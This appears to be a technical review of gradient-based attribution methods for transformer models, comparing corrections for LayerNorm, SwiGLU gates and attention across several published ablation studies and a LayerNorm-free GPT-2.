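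*GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) makes this objection for a brain-scan classifier whose attention weights depend on both a signal branch and a gate branch. It proposes a rule that shares relevance between the branches, and warns against sharing in proportion to the pre-activations because their scales are unbounded. In SwiGLU, for example, proportional sharing at g = 2 and u = 3 gives the gate 40% of the relevance. Multiplying the up weights by ten and dividing the down weights by ten leaves the layer's output unchanged but reduces the gate's share to 6%. Fixed shares avoid this problem, although splitting a product of three or more factors equally at each multiplication gives results that depend on how the program brackets them.

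Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made the most direct comparison of freezing and splitting in Mamba, which multiplies the output of its running state by a SiLU gate. They changed only the rule for this product and measured faithfulness by removing parts of the input, with higher scores being better.

| Rule for the gate | SST-2 (text) | ImageNet (images) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate frozen | 1.577 | 3.592 |
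| Equal split | 1.978 | 4.715 |

They expected this result, because halving keeps the direction of the gradient, while freezing the gate discards one of the gradient's two terms. They did not test freezing the other branch, which carries information from earlier tokens. In SwiGLU, both branches are plain projections of the same vector, so they are more alike than Mamba's, and the advantage of halving may differ in size there.

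### LTP: weighting the two paths

LTP treats the shares as settings that one can change. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, in *Dual Path Attribution*, presented the method under that earlier name. It works in three steps:

1. Run the model once and store its activations.
2. Take the row of the final matrix that belongs to the chosen next token. The dot product of this row, t, with the last normalised vector is the token's logit.
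3. Move backward through the blocks, adding to t what each feed-forward and attention layer passes back. The score of any component is the dot product of its output with the version of t at that point.

The vector passed backward is a modified gradient, so the scores are a form of gradient × input. One backward pass computes the scores for every component. On a set of long reading-comprehension prompts, this took Jantsch and colleagues 129 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching.

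For one SwiGLU neuron, let λ be the dot product of t with the neuron's output weights, which measures how strongly the neuron's output raises the logit. LTP sends back

μ_up · SiLU(g) · λ · w_up + μ_gate · [SiLU(g)/g] · u · λ · w_gate, where μ_up + μ_gate = 1

The w's are the neuron's input weights, rescaled by RMSNorm with its divisor frozen. The first term treats the gate as a constant, and the second treats u as a constant. The paper's main text omits the factor u from the gate term, but the appendix derivation includes it. Anyone implementing LTP needs this factor, because in the running example the gate path gives 5.285 with u and 1.762 without it.

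Jantsch and colleagues describe SiLU(g)/g as an approximation to the slope of SiLU, though it is a rather loose one. At g = 2 the ratio is 0.881 and the slope is 1.091, and at g = −2 they are 0.119 and −0.091. But the ratio equals σ(g), so using it has the same effect as freezing the sigmoid, whereas a more accurate slope would bring the surplus back.

By default, LTP gives half the credit to each branch of the feed-forward product. In attention, it gives half to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, and it uses AttnLRP's rule for the softmax. These defaults match AttnLRP's rules apart from small stabilising constants, so the two methods differ mainly in LTP's adjustable weights. Jantsch and colleagues did not include AttnLRP as a baseline.

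LTP loses some relevance because it uses AttnLRP's softmax rule. On 200 factual prompts, the sum of the input scores differed from the logit by an average of 73% of the logit's value, compared with 101% for ordinary gradient × input. Jantsch and colleagues estimate that about 2.3% is lost per layer, which accounts for the whole 73% over the model's 32 layers.

### What happened when the weights changed

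Jantsch and colleagues varied the up branch's share from 0 to 1 in Llama-3.1-8B while keeping the attention weights at their defaults. They scored each setting by the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve, so a higher score is better. They ranked tokens in one test, using IMDb film reviews, and attention heads and neurons in another, using IOI, a set of prompts like the one about Mary and John.

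| Share of the up branch | IMDb, tokens | IOI, components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all to the gate) | 32.42 | 144.35 |
| 0.1 | – | 153.37 |
| 0.2 | 38.06 | 148.56 |
| 0.3 | – | 132.52 |
| 0.4 | 38.88 | – |
| 0.5 (default) | 38.26 | 87.74 |
| 0.6 | 36.93 | – |
| 0.7 | – | 56.83 |
| 0.9 | 29.56 | – |
| 1 (gate frozen) | 26.15 | 45.04 |

Freezing the gate gave the worst results in both tests. Assigning all the relevance to the gate worked better on IMDb and more than three times as well on IOI, the opposite of what we would expect from the LSTM convention.

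An equal split was close to the best setting for tokens, but for components, every setting that gave the gate 70% or more scored much higher. Jantsch and colleagues still recommend equal weights as a default for any task, because they avoid the sharp losses at the extremes. The token results do show those losses, but on IOI, giving everything to the gate also beat the default by a wide margin.

The results for attention weights were different. Giving half of the credit to the values was the best setting on IOI and within 0.1 points of the best on IMDb. For the other half, giving more to the queries worked better on IMDb, while giving more to the keys worked better on IOI.

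These results do not yet justify setting the gate's share to 90%. The component test used one model and one family of template sentences, and Jantsch and colleagues chose the best weights on the same data they used for scoring. Some IOI scores also exceed 100, which, like a CPR above 1, happens when the selection leaves out components that work against the right answer, so the weights may partly reflect how well each setting avoids those components. Jantsch and colleagues suggest that gates, queries and keys matter more for telling individual components apart, but they did not test this explanation separately.

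### A neuron whose gate carries the evidence

Suppose a neuron's gate responds to a feature e, which is 1 if a review contains an insult and 0 otherwise, and its up branch responds to a feature c, which is about 1 in every review. With g = 2e and u = 3c, the neuron outputs 5.285 for a review with an insult, the same as before, and zero for a review without one.

| Rule | Score of e | Score of c | Sum |
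|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 6.545 | 5.285 | 11.829 |
| Gate frozen | 0 | 5.285 | 5.285 |
| Equal split, sigmoid not frozen | 3.272 | 2.642 | 5.915 |
| Equal split, sigmoid frozen | 2.642 | 2.642 | 5.285 |
| 90% to the gate, sigmoid frozen | 4.756 | 0.528 | 5.285 |
| Up branch frozen, sigmoid frozen | 5.285 | 0 | 5.285 |

Freezing the gate gives the insult no credit, even though it is the only thing the neuron responds to that varies between reviews. The equal split is defensible if the reference is an input of zeros. But a user who wants to know why the model treated this review differently from a polite one would want e to get all the credit.

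Attribution patching compares the review with a polite one, which solves only part of the problem. The score of c is then zero under every rule, because c is the same in both reviews. The score of e is the same as in the table, but its true effect is 5.285. The equal split therefore attributes half of this effect to e, and freezing the gate attributes none.

If the roles were reversed, with the evidence in the up branch and a constant gate, freezing the gate would be exactly right. No fixed weight can suit both neurons. With a second prompt, one can calculate the shares for each neuron instead. Let a be SiLU(g), and let a′ and u′ be the values of a and u in the second prompt. Then

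au − a′u′ = ½(a − a′)(u + u′) + ½(a + a′)(u − u′)

The first term is the Shapley value of the change in the gate, and the second is the Shapley value of the change in the up branch. In the insult example, they are 5.285 and 0. If both branches are zero on the second prompt, the formula splits the credit equally between them.

Even these shares assume that both branches change completely from one prompt to the other. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse for queries and keys, and the same applies here because a single attention head may feed one branch much more than the other. For example, head A might contribute 2 to the example neuron's gate and 0.3 to its up branch, while head B contributes nothing to the gate and 2.7 to the up branch.

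| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of removing the head | 5.285 | 4.756 |
| Gradient estimate, sigmoid frozen, not halved | 5.813 | 4.756 |
| Gradient estimate, sigmoid frozen, halved | 2.907 | 2.378 |

The estimates without halving are exact for head B and 10% too high for head A, which feeds both branches. The halved estimates are far below the effect of removing either head alone, but they add up to 5.285, the effect of removing both. Edin and colleagues kept the halving in GIM because, although it is coarse, it consistently made their explanations more faithful.

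## Which corrections matter: undoing them one at a time

A distorted gradient does not always rank tokens badly, so a correction can be right in theory and still make little difference. Ablation studies measure this difference by removing one correction from a fully corrected method, or adding one to the ordinary gradient, and testing how much faithfulness changes. The two designs can give different results because the value of a correction often depends on which others are present.

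Ali and colleagues published the earliest of three such studies in 2022, using small classifiers without gated feed-forward layers. In 2024, Mehri and colleagues studied a vision transformer that uses SwiGLU. The most recent study, by Edin and colleagues, is the only one on general-purpose language models.

### Normalisation and attention in small classifiers

Ali and colleagues compared ordinary gradient × input with three corrected versions, which froze the attention weights, the LayerNorm divisors, or both. The table gives the area under the activation curve, where higher is better.

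| Dataset | No correction | Attention only | LayerNorm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | .920 | .911 | .935 | .939 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | .847 | .855 | .907 | .908 |
| BACE (molecules) | .646 | .645 | .702 | .707 |
| MNIST (digits) | .942 | .942 | .947 | .948 |
| Tweets, emotion | .652 | .675 | .735 | .750 |
| Tweets, hate | .772 | .797 | .829 | .838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | .651 | .668 | .710 | .713 |
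| Meld-S (dialogue, sentiment) | .591 | .594 | .632 | .635 |
| Semaine (dialogue, emotion) | .529 | .544 | .593 | .606 |

Freezing LayerNorm alone raised the score by an average of 0.049, compared with 0.009 for correcting attention alone and 0.055 for correcting both. The LayerNorm correction therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The attention correction alone did not help on IMDB, BACE or MNIST.

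The pruning error, where lower is better, follows a similar pattern. The attention correction alone raised it slightly on BACE (2.06 to 2.08) and tweet sentiment (1.41 to 1.43), and clearly on Meld-S (1.57 to 1.69). With LayerNorm already frozen, adding the attention correction lowered the error on SST-2 from 1.78 to 1.56. This is a much larger gain than the 0.001 in the activation score, so the activation score alone would understate the correction's value.

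These models were modest even for 2022. The SST-2 model classified 81.3% of test sentences correctly, and the graph transformers for BACE and MNIST had only two layers, so errors had little depth over which to build up. The scores have no error bars, so differences of 0.001 are not meaningful.

### Four operations in a vision transformer

Mehri and colleagues started with every correction applied to EVA2-S, a small vision transformer, and then undid them. They scored image patches with FullGrad+, which sums gradient × input at every layer's input and includes the bias scores.

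For the deletion test, they removed patches from 1,000 ImageNet images, highest-scored first, and measured how quickly the model stopped giving its original answer. They left these patches out of the input instead of painting them black, because a black patch can still carry information. For the segmentation test, they measured how well the scores separated the labelled object from the background in 5,000 images. Higher is better in both columns.

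| Correction undone | Deletion | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Activation functions | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| SwiGLU product | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Attention | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| Attention and LayerNorm | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| LayerNorm | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| All | 48.0 | 51.5 |
| Random ranking, for comparison | 21.2 | 37.7 |

Undoing the LayerNorm correction worsened deletion accuracy by 21.8 points, more than three times as much as undoing any other single correction. The version with every correction except LayerNorm was only 1.9 points better than the version with none. The versions ranked in the same order on three variants of the deletion test, which used the true label, the change in predicted probability, or both.

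Undoing the correction for LayerNorm, attention or the SwiGLU product lowered the segmentation score by between 7 and 9 points in each case, with the largest drop for the SwiGLU product. Whether the LayerNorm correction matters most therefore depends on the test, though deletion is the better measure because a faithful explanation need not highlight the object.

Correcting the activation functions made no measurable difference. Mehri and colleagues attribute this to the gates often being saturated (almost fully open or closed), where SiLU's surplus is small. This is plausible, but the ablation does not show what values the inputs to SiLU take. A model in which many of these inputs are around 2 or −2 could benefit more from the correction. Leaving out the bias scores was almost as harmless, with a deletion score of 71.5.

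For deletion, the losses from undoing one correction at a time add up to 33.1 points, but the loss from undoing all the corrections at once was only 23.7. The individual losses are therefore not shares of the total improvement.

### Why undoing only LayerNorm was worse

The oddest result in the table is that undoing the LayerNorm correction alone gave a deletion score of 49.9, while undoing the attention correction as well raised it to 61.2. The interaction between these two corrections is easier to see with the four relevant results arranged in a square. All four use the SwiGLU and activation corrections.

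| Deletion score | LayerNorm ordinary | LayerNorm frozen |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention ordinary** | 61.2 | 65.2 |
| **Attention frozen** | 49.9 | 71.7 |

Freezing the attention weights gained 6.5 points when LayerNorm was also frozen, but lost 11.3 when it was not. Freezing LayerNorm gained 4.0 points without frozen attention weights and 21.8 with them.

Mehri and colleagues do not discuss this reversal, so any explanation is an inference. An uncorrected LayerNorm brings total relevance close to zero however much arrives from above. The inflation caused by multiplication therefore cannot offset the loss caused by normalisation in the totals, so the reversal cannot be explained there by saying that correcting only the inflation leaves the loss unopposed.

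The errors could still offset each other in the ranking, so that more accurate attention gradients make it worse. In a model that normalises before each layer, a token's score without the LayerNorm correction is roughly the negative of the relevance of what the layers added at its position. Suppose that relevance is truly 3 at one patch and 1 at another. If the attention correction makes the estimates accurate, the patches score −3 and −1, and the less important patch ranks first. If ordinary attention gradients distort the estimates to 1 and 2, the scores are −1 and −2, and the order happens to be right.

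This is probably not the whole explanation. A score of 49.9 is far above the 21.2 of a random ranking, so the ranking is not simply reversed. FullGrad+ also counts biases and the inputs of later layers.

The reversal does not appear in the segmentation scores, where freezing the attention weights helped by 5.9 points with ordinary LayerNorm (from 66.2 to 72.1) and by 7.2 points with frozen LayerNorm. It also did not appear on most of the datasets that Ali and colleagues used, where freezing attention alone usually helped a little. The safer conclusion is that freezing attention weights is unreliable unless LayerNorm is frozen too.

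### Language models with gated feed-forward layers

Edin and colleagues removed the three parts of GIM (frozen normalisation, the equal split and the softened softmax gradient) one at a time. They used five models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters and six datasets of 199 to 300 examples each, covering question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. They scored input tokens rather than internal components to save computation. They expect the results to carry over to components because both kinds of score use the same gradients.

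For Llama-3.2 1B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, the results were:

| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Without frozen normalisation | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Without equal split | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Without softened softmax | 0.68 | 0.28 |

Of the three corrections, the equal split helped most consistently. Removing it made both sufficiency and comprehensiveness worse in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. Unfreezing the normalisation made sufficiency worse in 29 combinations and comprehensiveness worse in 22. Removing the softened softmax lowered comprehensiveness in 17 and raised it in 9.

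Edin and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, adding each part alone to the ordinary gradient. Together, the two experiments cover all eight combinations. Averaging their published scores over the 30 model–dataset pairs gives:

| Frozen normalisation | Equal split | Softened softmax | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| yes | – | – | 0.39 | 0.58 |
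| – | yes | – | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| – | – | yes | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| yes | – | yes | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| – | yes | yes | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| yes | yes | – | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Frozen normalisation alone raised comprehensiveness by 0.01 and the equal split alone raised it by 0.11, but together they raised it by 0.28. The gap is larger for sufficiency, which improved by 0.03 and 0.04 when they were applied separately and by 0.28 when they were applied together. Edin and colleagues describe the three parts as strongly synergistic, but in these averages nearly all of the synergy is between frozen normalisation and the equal split.

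### Why frozen normalisation needs the equal split

The scaling argument suggests a reason, although the ablation does not test it. Freezing the divisor lets relevance through, including any that a product has duplicated. If each SwiGLU product doubles the relevance passing through it, relevance that passes through three of them is multiplied by eight, while relevance that follows only the skip connections is unchanged.

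If this is right, the equal split should matter more in deeper models, and the results are consistent with that. Removing the equal split from GIM lowered average comprehensiveness by 0.15 on Llama-3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and by 0.29 to 0.38 on the other four models, which have 26 to 36 layers. Freezing the normalisation alone raised comprehensiveness from 0.35 to 0.50 on Llama-3.2 1B but lowered it by about 0.1 on both Qwen models. Five models from three families are too few to establish a trend, though, and they differ in more than depth.

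The same reasoning could explain why freezing LayerNorm alone worked so well for Ali and colleagues. Their classifiers had no SwiGLU products, so less duplicated relevance passed through the frozen divisor.

### The exception of Qwen-2.5 3B

On one model, freezing the normalisation seems to involve a trade-off. These are the scores for Qwen-2.5 3B with full GIM and with only the normalisation unfrozen:

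| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, frozen | Comprehensiveness, unfrozen | Sufficiency, frozen | Sufficiency, unfrozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| FEVER | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| HateXplain | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Movie reviews | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| SciFact | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Twitter | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Unfreezing raised comprehensiveness on five datasets and left it unchanged on SciFact. The gain on FEVER is too small to interpret, but the gains on HateXplain and the movie reviews are larger than the reported standard deviations. Sufficiency got worse on every dataset except HateXplain.

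The ordinary normalisation gradient therefore seems to have been better at identifying this model's most influential tokens, but worse at identifying those that could be removed with little effect.

The softened softmax does not explain the exception, because adding frozen normalisation to the equal split without the softened softmax still lowered the model's average comprehensiveness, from 0.73 to 0.65, and hardly changed sufficiency. Not all Qwen models show the exception either. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, unfreezing the normalisation in GIM lowered average comprehensiveness from 0.70 to 0.55 and raised sufficiency from 0.29 to 0.73. Edin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

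### How much the softened softmax adds

Once the other two corrections are in place, softening the softmax gradient improves the averages only slightly. Removing this correction improved both averages on Qwen-2.5 1.5B but worsened both on Qwen-2.5 3B. More than half of the drop in sufficiency on the 3B model came from HateXplain, where the score worsened from 0.51 to 0.91.

GIM's temperature of 2 adds some uncertainty because Edin and colleagues tuned it on Gemma-2 2B with FEVER and HateXplain, so those two combinations are not independent tests. In their later comparison of temperatures, the published results for 1.5 and 2.5 are identical for every model on at least three datasets, while those for 2 differ. This looks like a copying error, so the results cannot be used to make fine distinctions between nearby temperatures. The damage from a very high temperature is clearer in some cases.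 On SciFact, Qwen-2.5 1.5B's sufficiency worsened from 0.20 with the ordinary softmax gradient to 0.46 at a temperature of 100.

Scoring tokens may also be a poor way to test this correction. The softened softmax only changes the relevance that flows through queries and keys, and a token can still receive credit through its values. An attention head that mainly affects where a later head attends does not have this other route. The correction could therefore matter more when scoring components, but Edin and colleagues did not repeat the ablation for them.

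### Where the studies agree, and what they leave entangled

In all three studies, a version with frozen normalisation gave the best average results. Freezing the attention weights as well helped in both studies that tried it. Both studies of models with SwiGLU found that an equal split improved faithfulness, although only Mehri and colleagues tested it at the SwiGLU product alone.

*RelP* (2025), a method for finding circuits in language models, uses a similar selection of rules. It freezes the normalisation divisors and corrects the activation functions in every model. It applies the equal split only in Qwen2 and Gemma-2, the models with gated feed-forward layers. It has no special rule for attention, but that alone is not evidence that one would not help.

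It is least clear which equal split matters. Edin and colleagues halve the gradient in three places: where attention weights multiply values, where queries multiply keys, and where the two SwiGLU branches multiply each other. Their ablation switches all three on or off together, so the large loss from removing them could come mostly from one.

Mehri and colleagues isolate the effect of the SwiGLU product, which was 4.7 points of deletion accuracy, but on an image model with frozen attention weights. The shares used by Jantsch and colleagues always add up to one, so their experiments show how best to divide the credit but don't test what happens if double counting remains. Switching off GIM's three halvings one at a time would settle the question, and the published code should make this a small experiment.

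The attention results are also hard to combine. Ali et al. and Mehri et al. compared freezing the attention weights with using the ordinary gradient. Edin et al. let gradients flow through the weights and varied the correction to those gradients. None of the three ablations compares freezing the weights with correcting the gradients through them, so they cannot show which is better with everything else equal.

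Each study also switched a correction on or off in every layer at once, which can hide differences between layers. In single-layer tests by You and colleagues, freezing BERT's attention weights helped most around layers 6 and 10 on SST. A correction with a small average effect could be important in a few layers and useless or harmful in the rest.

Finally, the ablations cover a narrow range of models. Mehri and colleagues tested the full set of corrections on eight kinds of image model, including MLP-Mixer, which benefited despite having no attention. But they undid the corrections separately only on EVA2-S, with one attribution method. The largest model in any of the three ablations has about 3 billion parameters and 36 layers. If duplicated relevance compounds with depth, leaving out the equal split would do more damage in the much deeper models that people now want to explain.

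## What changes when the component itself is absent

The corrections in these ablations change only the backward pass, so the model stays the same. In a model that lacks the component altogether, both the gradient and the effects it should predict are different, so the results need not match those of freezing.

### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters). They replaced each layer's divisor with a fixed number, the average standard deviation over a batch of text, which removed the layer's non-linearity.

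Replacing every LayerNorm at once damages the model irreparably, so they were replaced one at a time while the model was trained further on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In GPT-2 Small, the LayerNorms before the feed-forward layers were replaced first, one every two steps starting at step 20. The ones for queries and keys followed, then the ones for values, and finally, at step 104, the one before the logits. Training continued to step 300, about 157 million tokens in total. An extra penalty during training kept the standard deviations similar across positions, because a fixed divisor only suits vectors of similar size.

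The two controls were the original model and a copy that kept its LayerNorms and received the same number of training steps without the extra penalty. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. The Pile is a broader collection of text than OpenWebText.

| Model | OpenWebText: original | OpenWebText: fine-tuned control | OpenWebText: no LayerNorm | Pile: original | Pile: fine-tuned control | Pile: no LayerNorm |
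|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models without LayerNorm beat the originals on OpenWebText, probably because of their extra training on that text, since the fine-tuned controls did better still. On the Pile, the loss of the models without LayerNorm was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the originals. A gap of 0.10 means the model assigns the correct next token about 9% less probability, on geometric average. Longer training did not close the gap to the controls.

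The Pile figures leave out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. With those included, the loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the difference, probably because the final LayerNorm limits the length of the last vector, and therefore the size of the logits. Without it, an unusual token can produce very large logits.

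### The error of direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is the frozen-divisor score that Rushing and Nanda compared with the measured effect of replacing a head. It counts only what a component adds to a logit through the skip connections:

DLA(c) = LN_frozen(c) · w

Here c is the component's output and w holds the output weights of the chosen token. LN_frozen uses the divisor from the intact model and leaves out the learned shift. The true direct effect comes from subtracting c from the final residual vector r and normalising again:

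DE(c) = LN(r) · w − LN(r − c) · w

Suppose the layer is an RMSNorm, r is (3, 4), the component wrote (1, 0), and the logit is the first entry after normalisation. The true direct effect is 3/3.536 − 2/3.162 = 0.216. Direct logit attribution gives 1/3.536 = 0.283, which is 31% too high, because removing the component also shrinks the divisor. If the divisor were always 3.5, both calculations would give 0.286.

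Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The error is the average absolute difference between the two, as a percentage of the average size of the direct effect.

| Model | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| Fine-tuned control | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| No LayerNorm | 0.00% | 0.00–0.00% |

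The zero follows from algebra because the two formulas are identical once the divisor is fixed, and it would hold even if training had ruined the model. The 49% is more informative because it shows how far a frozen score can be from the effect of removing a head, even when no other layer intervenes. The same rescaling that produces self-repair in normalisation layers causes this gap.

Some of this error may be harmless, because adding the same constant to every logit does not change the model's probabilities. Rescaling the final vector rescales any such constant, and the comparison counts that change as error because it used only the correct token's logit. Using the difference between two logits would cancel it.

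A head's direct effect, even when measured exactly, is only part of its influence. A head that works by changing where a later head attends can have zero direct effect and still determine the answer.

### Attribution patching did not improve

Attribution patching includes effects through later layers, and researchers had expected LayerNorm to be a major source of its errors. Baroni and colleagues quote Neel Nanda, who introduced the method, calling LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". They tested this expectation with 480 prompts like the one about Mary and John, each paired with versions that put the names in other orders. At every layer and token position, they replaced the entire residual vector before the block with the corresponding vector from the paired prompt. They compared the measured change in the normalised logit difference with the gradient's estimate of it.

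For each layer of GPT-2 Small, they summed the absolute errors over all positions, then subtracted the total for the model without LayerNorm from the total for the fine-tuned control. A positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm had helped. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so they found no improvement. They conclude that the errors probably come from other non-linear operations.

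This seems to conflict with the large gains from freezing LayerNorm in the vision transformer that Mehri and colleagues studied. But the two experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the results.

### Patching and deletion test different changes

Deleting a vector sets it to zero, which changes only its length. By the scaling argument, the gradient of a normalisation layer does not capture such a change. Patching in the vector from a similar prompt mostly changes the direction, and the gradient estimates the effect of that much better. The table shows both cases for an RMSNorm layer with the input (3, 4), taking the output for a zero vector to be zero.

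| New vector | Actual change in the output | Ordinary gradient | Divisor frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−0.849, −1.131) | (0, 0) | (−0.849, −1.131) |
| (4, 3) | (0.283, −0.283) | (0.317, −0.238) | (0.283, −0.283) |

The ordinary gradient misses the whole effect of deletion, but its error for the patch is only 14% of the length of the actual change. In general, if the two vectors have equal length and the angle between them is θ, the relative error is sin(θ/2), which is 26% at 30 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees. Two prompts that differ only in the order of their names probably produce fairly similar vectors at many positions, in which case LayerNorm contributes little error there.

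Token scores from gradient × input use zero as their reference, so they correspond to the first row. The patching result therefore does not show that freezing is unnecessary for them. A more direct comparison would compute gradient × input in the public GPT-2 models with and without LayerNorm and test both sets of scores by deletion.

### The other operations remained uncorrected

The model without LayerNorm still has its softmax, its two attention products and its GELU, all with ordinary gradients. Replacing a whole residual vector changes the query, key and value at that position together, which is when errors from the products are largest. The ablation closest to removing LayerNorm is freezing normalisation without any other correction. This hardly helped on average in Edin and colleagues' language models, but it did help in Ali and colleagues' small classifiers.

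Correcting the attention gradients in the model without LayerNorm would test whether they cause most of the remaining error. If they do, attribution patching should become more accurate in that model.

### Fine-tuning produced a different model

The fine-tuned control accounts for the effects of extra training, but it cannot account for how the model adapts to losing LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues found several such adaptations in GPT-2 Medium:

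- In the original, the vector at the first position grows to a length of about 3,600, far longer than at other positions. Without LayerNorm it stays between about 300 and 500.
- The share of attention heads that place at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55.3% to 45.3%.
- The entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, so the model became more confident. It was also less well calibrated.
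- Three neurons that regulate confidence by changing the final divisor no longer had any effect on the loss when the researchers replaced their activations with averages.

Removing LayerNorm could also make attention harder to approximate. Doubling a residual vector would then double its query and key (ignoring biases) instead of leaving them unchanged, so the score between two doubled vectors would quadruple before the softmax. Any accuracy gained by removing LayerNorm might therefore be lost in the attention heads. The extra training penalty makes large differences in vector length less common but does not rule out this loss.

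Running attribution patching with frozen divisors on the original GPT-2 Small, using the same 480 prompts, would change the estimates but not the measured effects. It would help show whether the lack of improvement comes from the task or from the fine-tuning.

The published data count against the claim that LayerNorm causes most of attribution patching's error at these sites. They don't show whether LayerNorm's error was small to begin with or was replaced by other errors when the model adapted to the layer's removal. They also provide little evidence about individual heads and neurons, or newer models with RMSNorm and SwiGLU.

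### A model without attention

MLP-Mixer is an image model that passes information between patches through feed-forward layers instead of attention. It has LayerNorm and GELU, but no softmax or multiplicative gate. Mehri and colleagues applied LibraGrad to its large version. The table gives deletion accuracy and segmentation scores, where higher is better.

| Method | Deletion, ordinary | Deletion, LibraGrad | Segmentation, ordinary | Segmentation, LibraGrad |
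|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 54.5 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 68.1 |
| FullGrad+ | 60.2 | 73.1 | 53.3 | 70.1 |
| XGradCAM+ | 58.3 | 65.1 | 53.3 | 62.8 |
| GradCAM+ | 57.7 | 61.9 | 52.2 | 57.8 |
| HiResCAM | 48.2 | 48.9 | 47.4 | 50.5 |
| Random ranking | 42.0 | – | 43.2 | – |

Gradient × input gained 22.5 points of deletion accuracy on the Mixer, compared with an average of 14.4 on seven transformers. Mehri and colleagues take the Mixer results as confirmation that unbalanced gradients, not attention, are the core problem. The results show that gradient explanations can go badly wrong without attention, but they don't show that attention is harmless in models that have it. Undoing the attention correction alone made the vision transformer's explanations less faithful.

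The LayerNorm correction may not explain nearly all of the Mixer's improvement, even though correcting the activation functions made no measurable difference in the ablation. CP-LRP also freezes the LayerNorm divisors, but it reached only 60.2 for deletion in the same comparison. Because the Mixer has no attention, CP-LRP's treatment of GELU should be one of its few remaining differences from LibraGrad. The implementations may differ elsewhere too, and only undoing the two corrections separately on the Mixer would settle the question.

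### A language model without a gate

Jantsch and colleagues tested whether LTP also works on GPT-2 Large, whose feed-forward layers use GELU and have no second branch to multiply.

Removing the gate did not make uncorrected scores for input tokens reliable. On Known 1000, a set of factual prompts, ordinary gradient × input scored 7.57 (recovery minus disruption), slightly below a random ranking at 7.88. LTP scored 18.23, and the next-best method scored 13.05.

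The results for attention heads and neurons were different. Both LTP and attribution patching had near-zero disruption scores on every model, so the table gives only the area under the recovery curve, where higher is better.

| Model | Known 1000: attribution patching | Known 1000: LTP | IOI: attribution patching | IOI: LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (no gate) | 230.65 | 191.11 | 142.03 | 112.31 |
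| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.39 | 123.50 | 84.39 | 86.87 |
| Llama-2-7B | 120.80 | 136.45 | 76.30 | 127.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.98 | 105.21 | 32.25 | 54.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.69 | 187.56 | 54.06 | 126.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 107.73 | 143.76 | 104.50 | 172.15 |

LTP led on all five SwiGLU models, and attribution patching led on GPT-2 Large. This is the expected result if the SwiGLU product causes much of the error in ordinary gradients for components. But GPT-2 Large, the only model in the table without a gate, is also the only one with LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm, and it is older and smaller than the rest, so any of these differences could explain the result.

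The ranking also depends on how many components one keeps. On GPT-2 Large, LTP restored the original probability with the fewest components, and attribution patching overtook it only when the selection was larger. The larger selections account for most of the area under the curve, so LTP may still have been the better choice for finding a small circuit.

### Dynamic Tanh

Dynamic Tanh, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, is an alternative to fine-tuning LayerNorm away. It applies tanh(αx) to each entry of the vector separately, with a learned α. Baroni and colleagues point out that it is still non-linear and can still affect interpretability, whereas their own replacement is linear.

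The distortion takes a different form, however. Tanh flattens out for large inputs, so its slope there is close to zero although its output is close to 1 or −1. Gradient × input then recovers only part of the output:

| αx | Output | Gradient × input | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.393 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.141 | 15% |
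| 3 | 0.995 | 0.030 | 3% |

Dynamic Tanh would preserve relevance for small entries and lose it for large ones, whereas LayerNorm loses it whatever the input. If a few entries are much larger than the others, their contributions would disappear.

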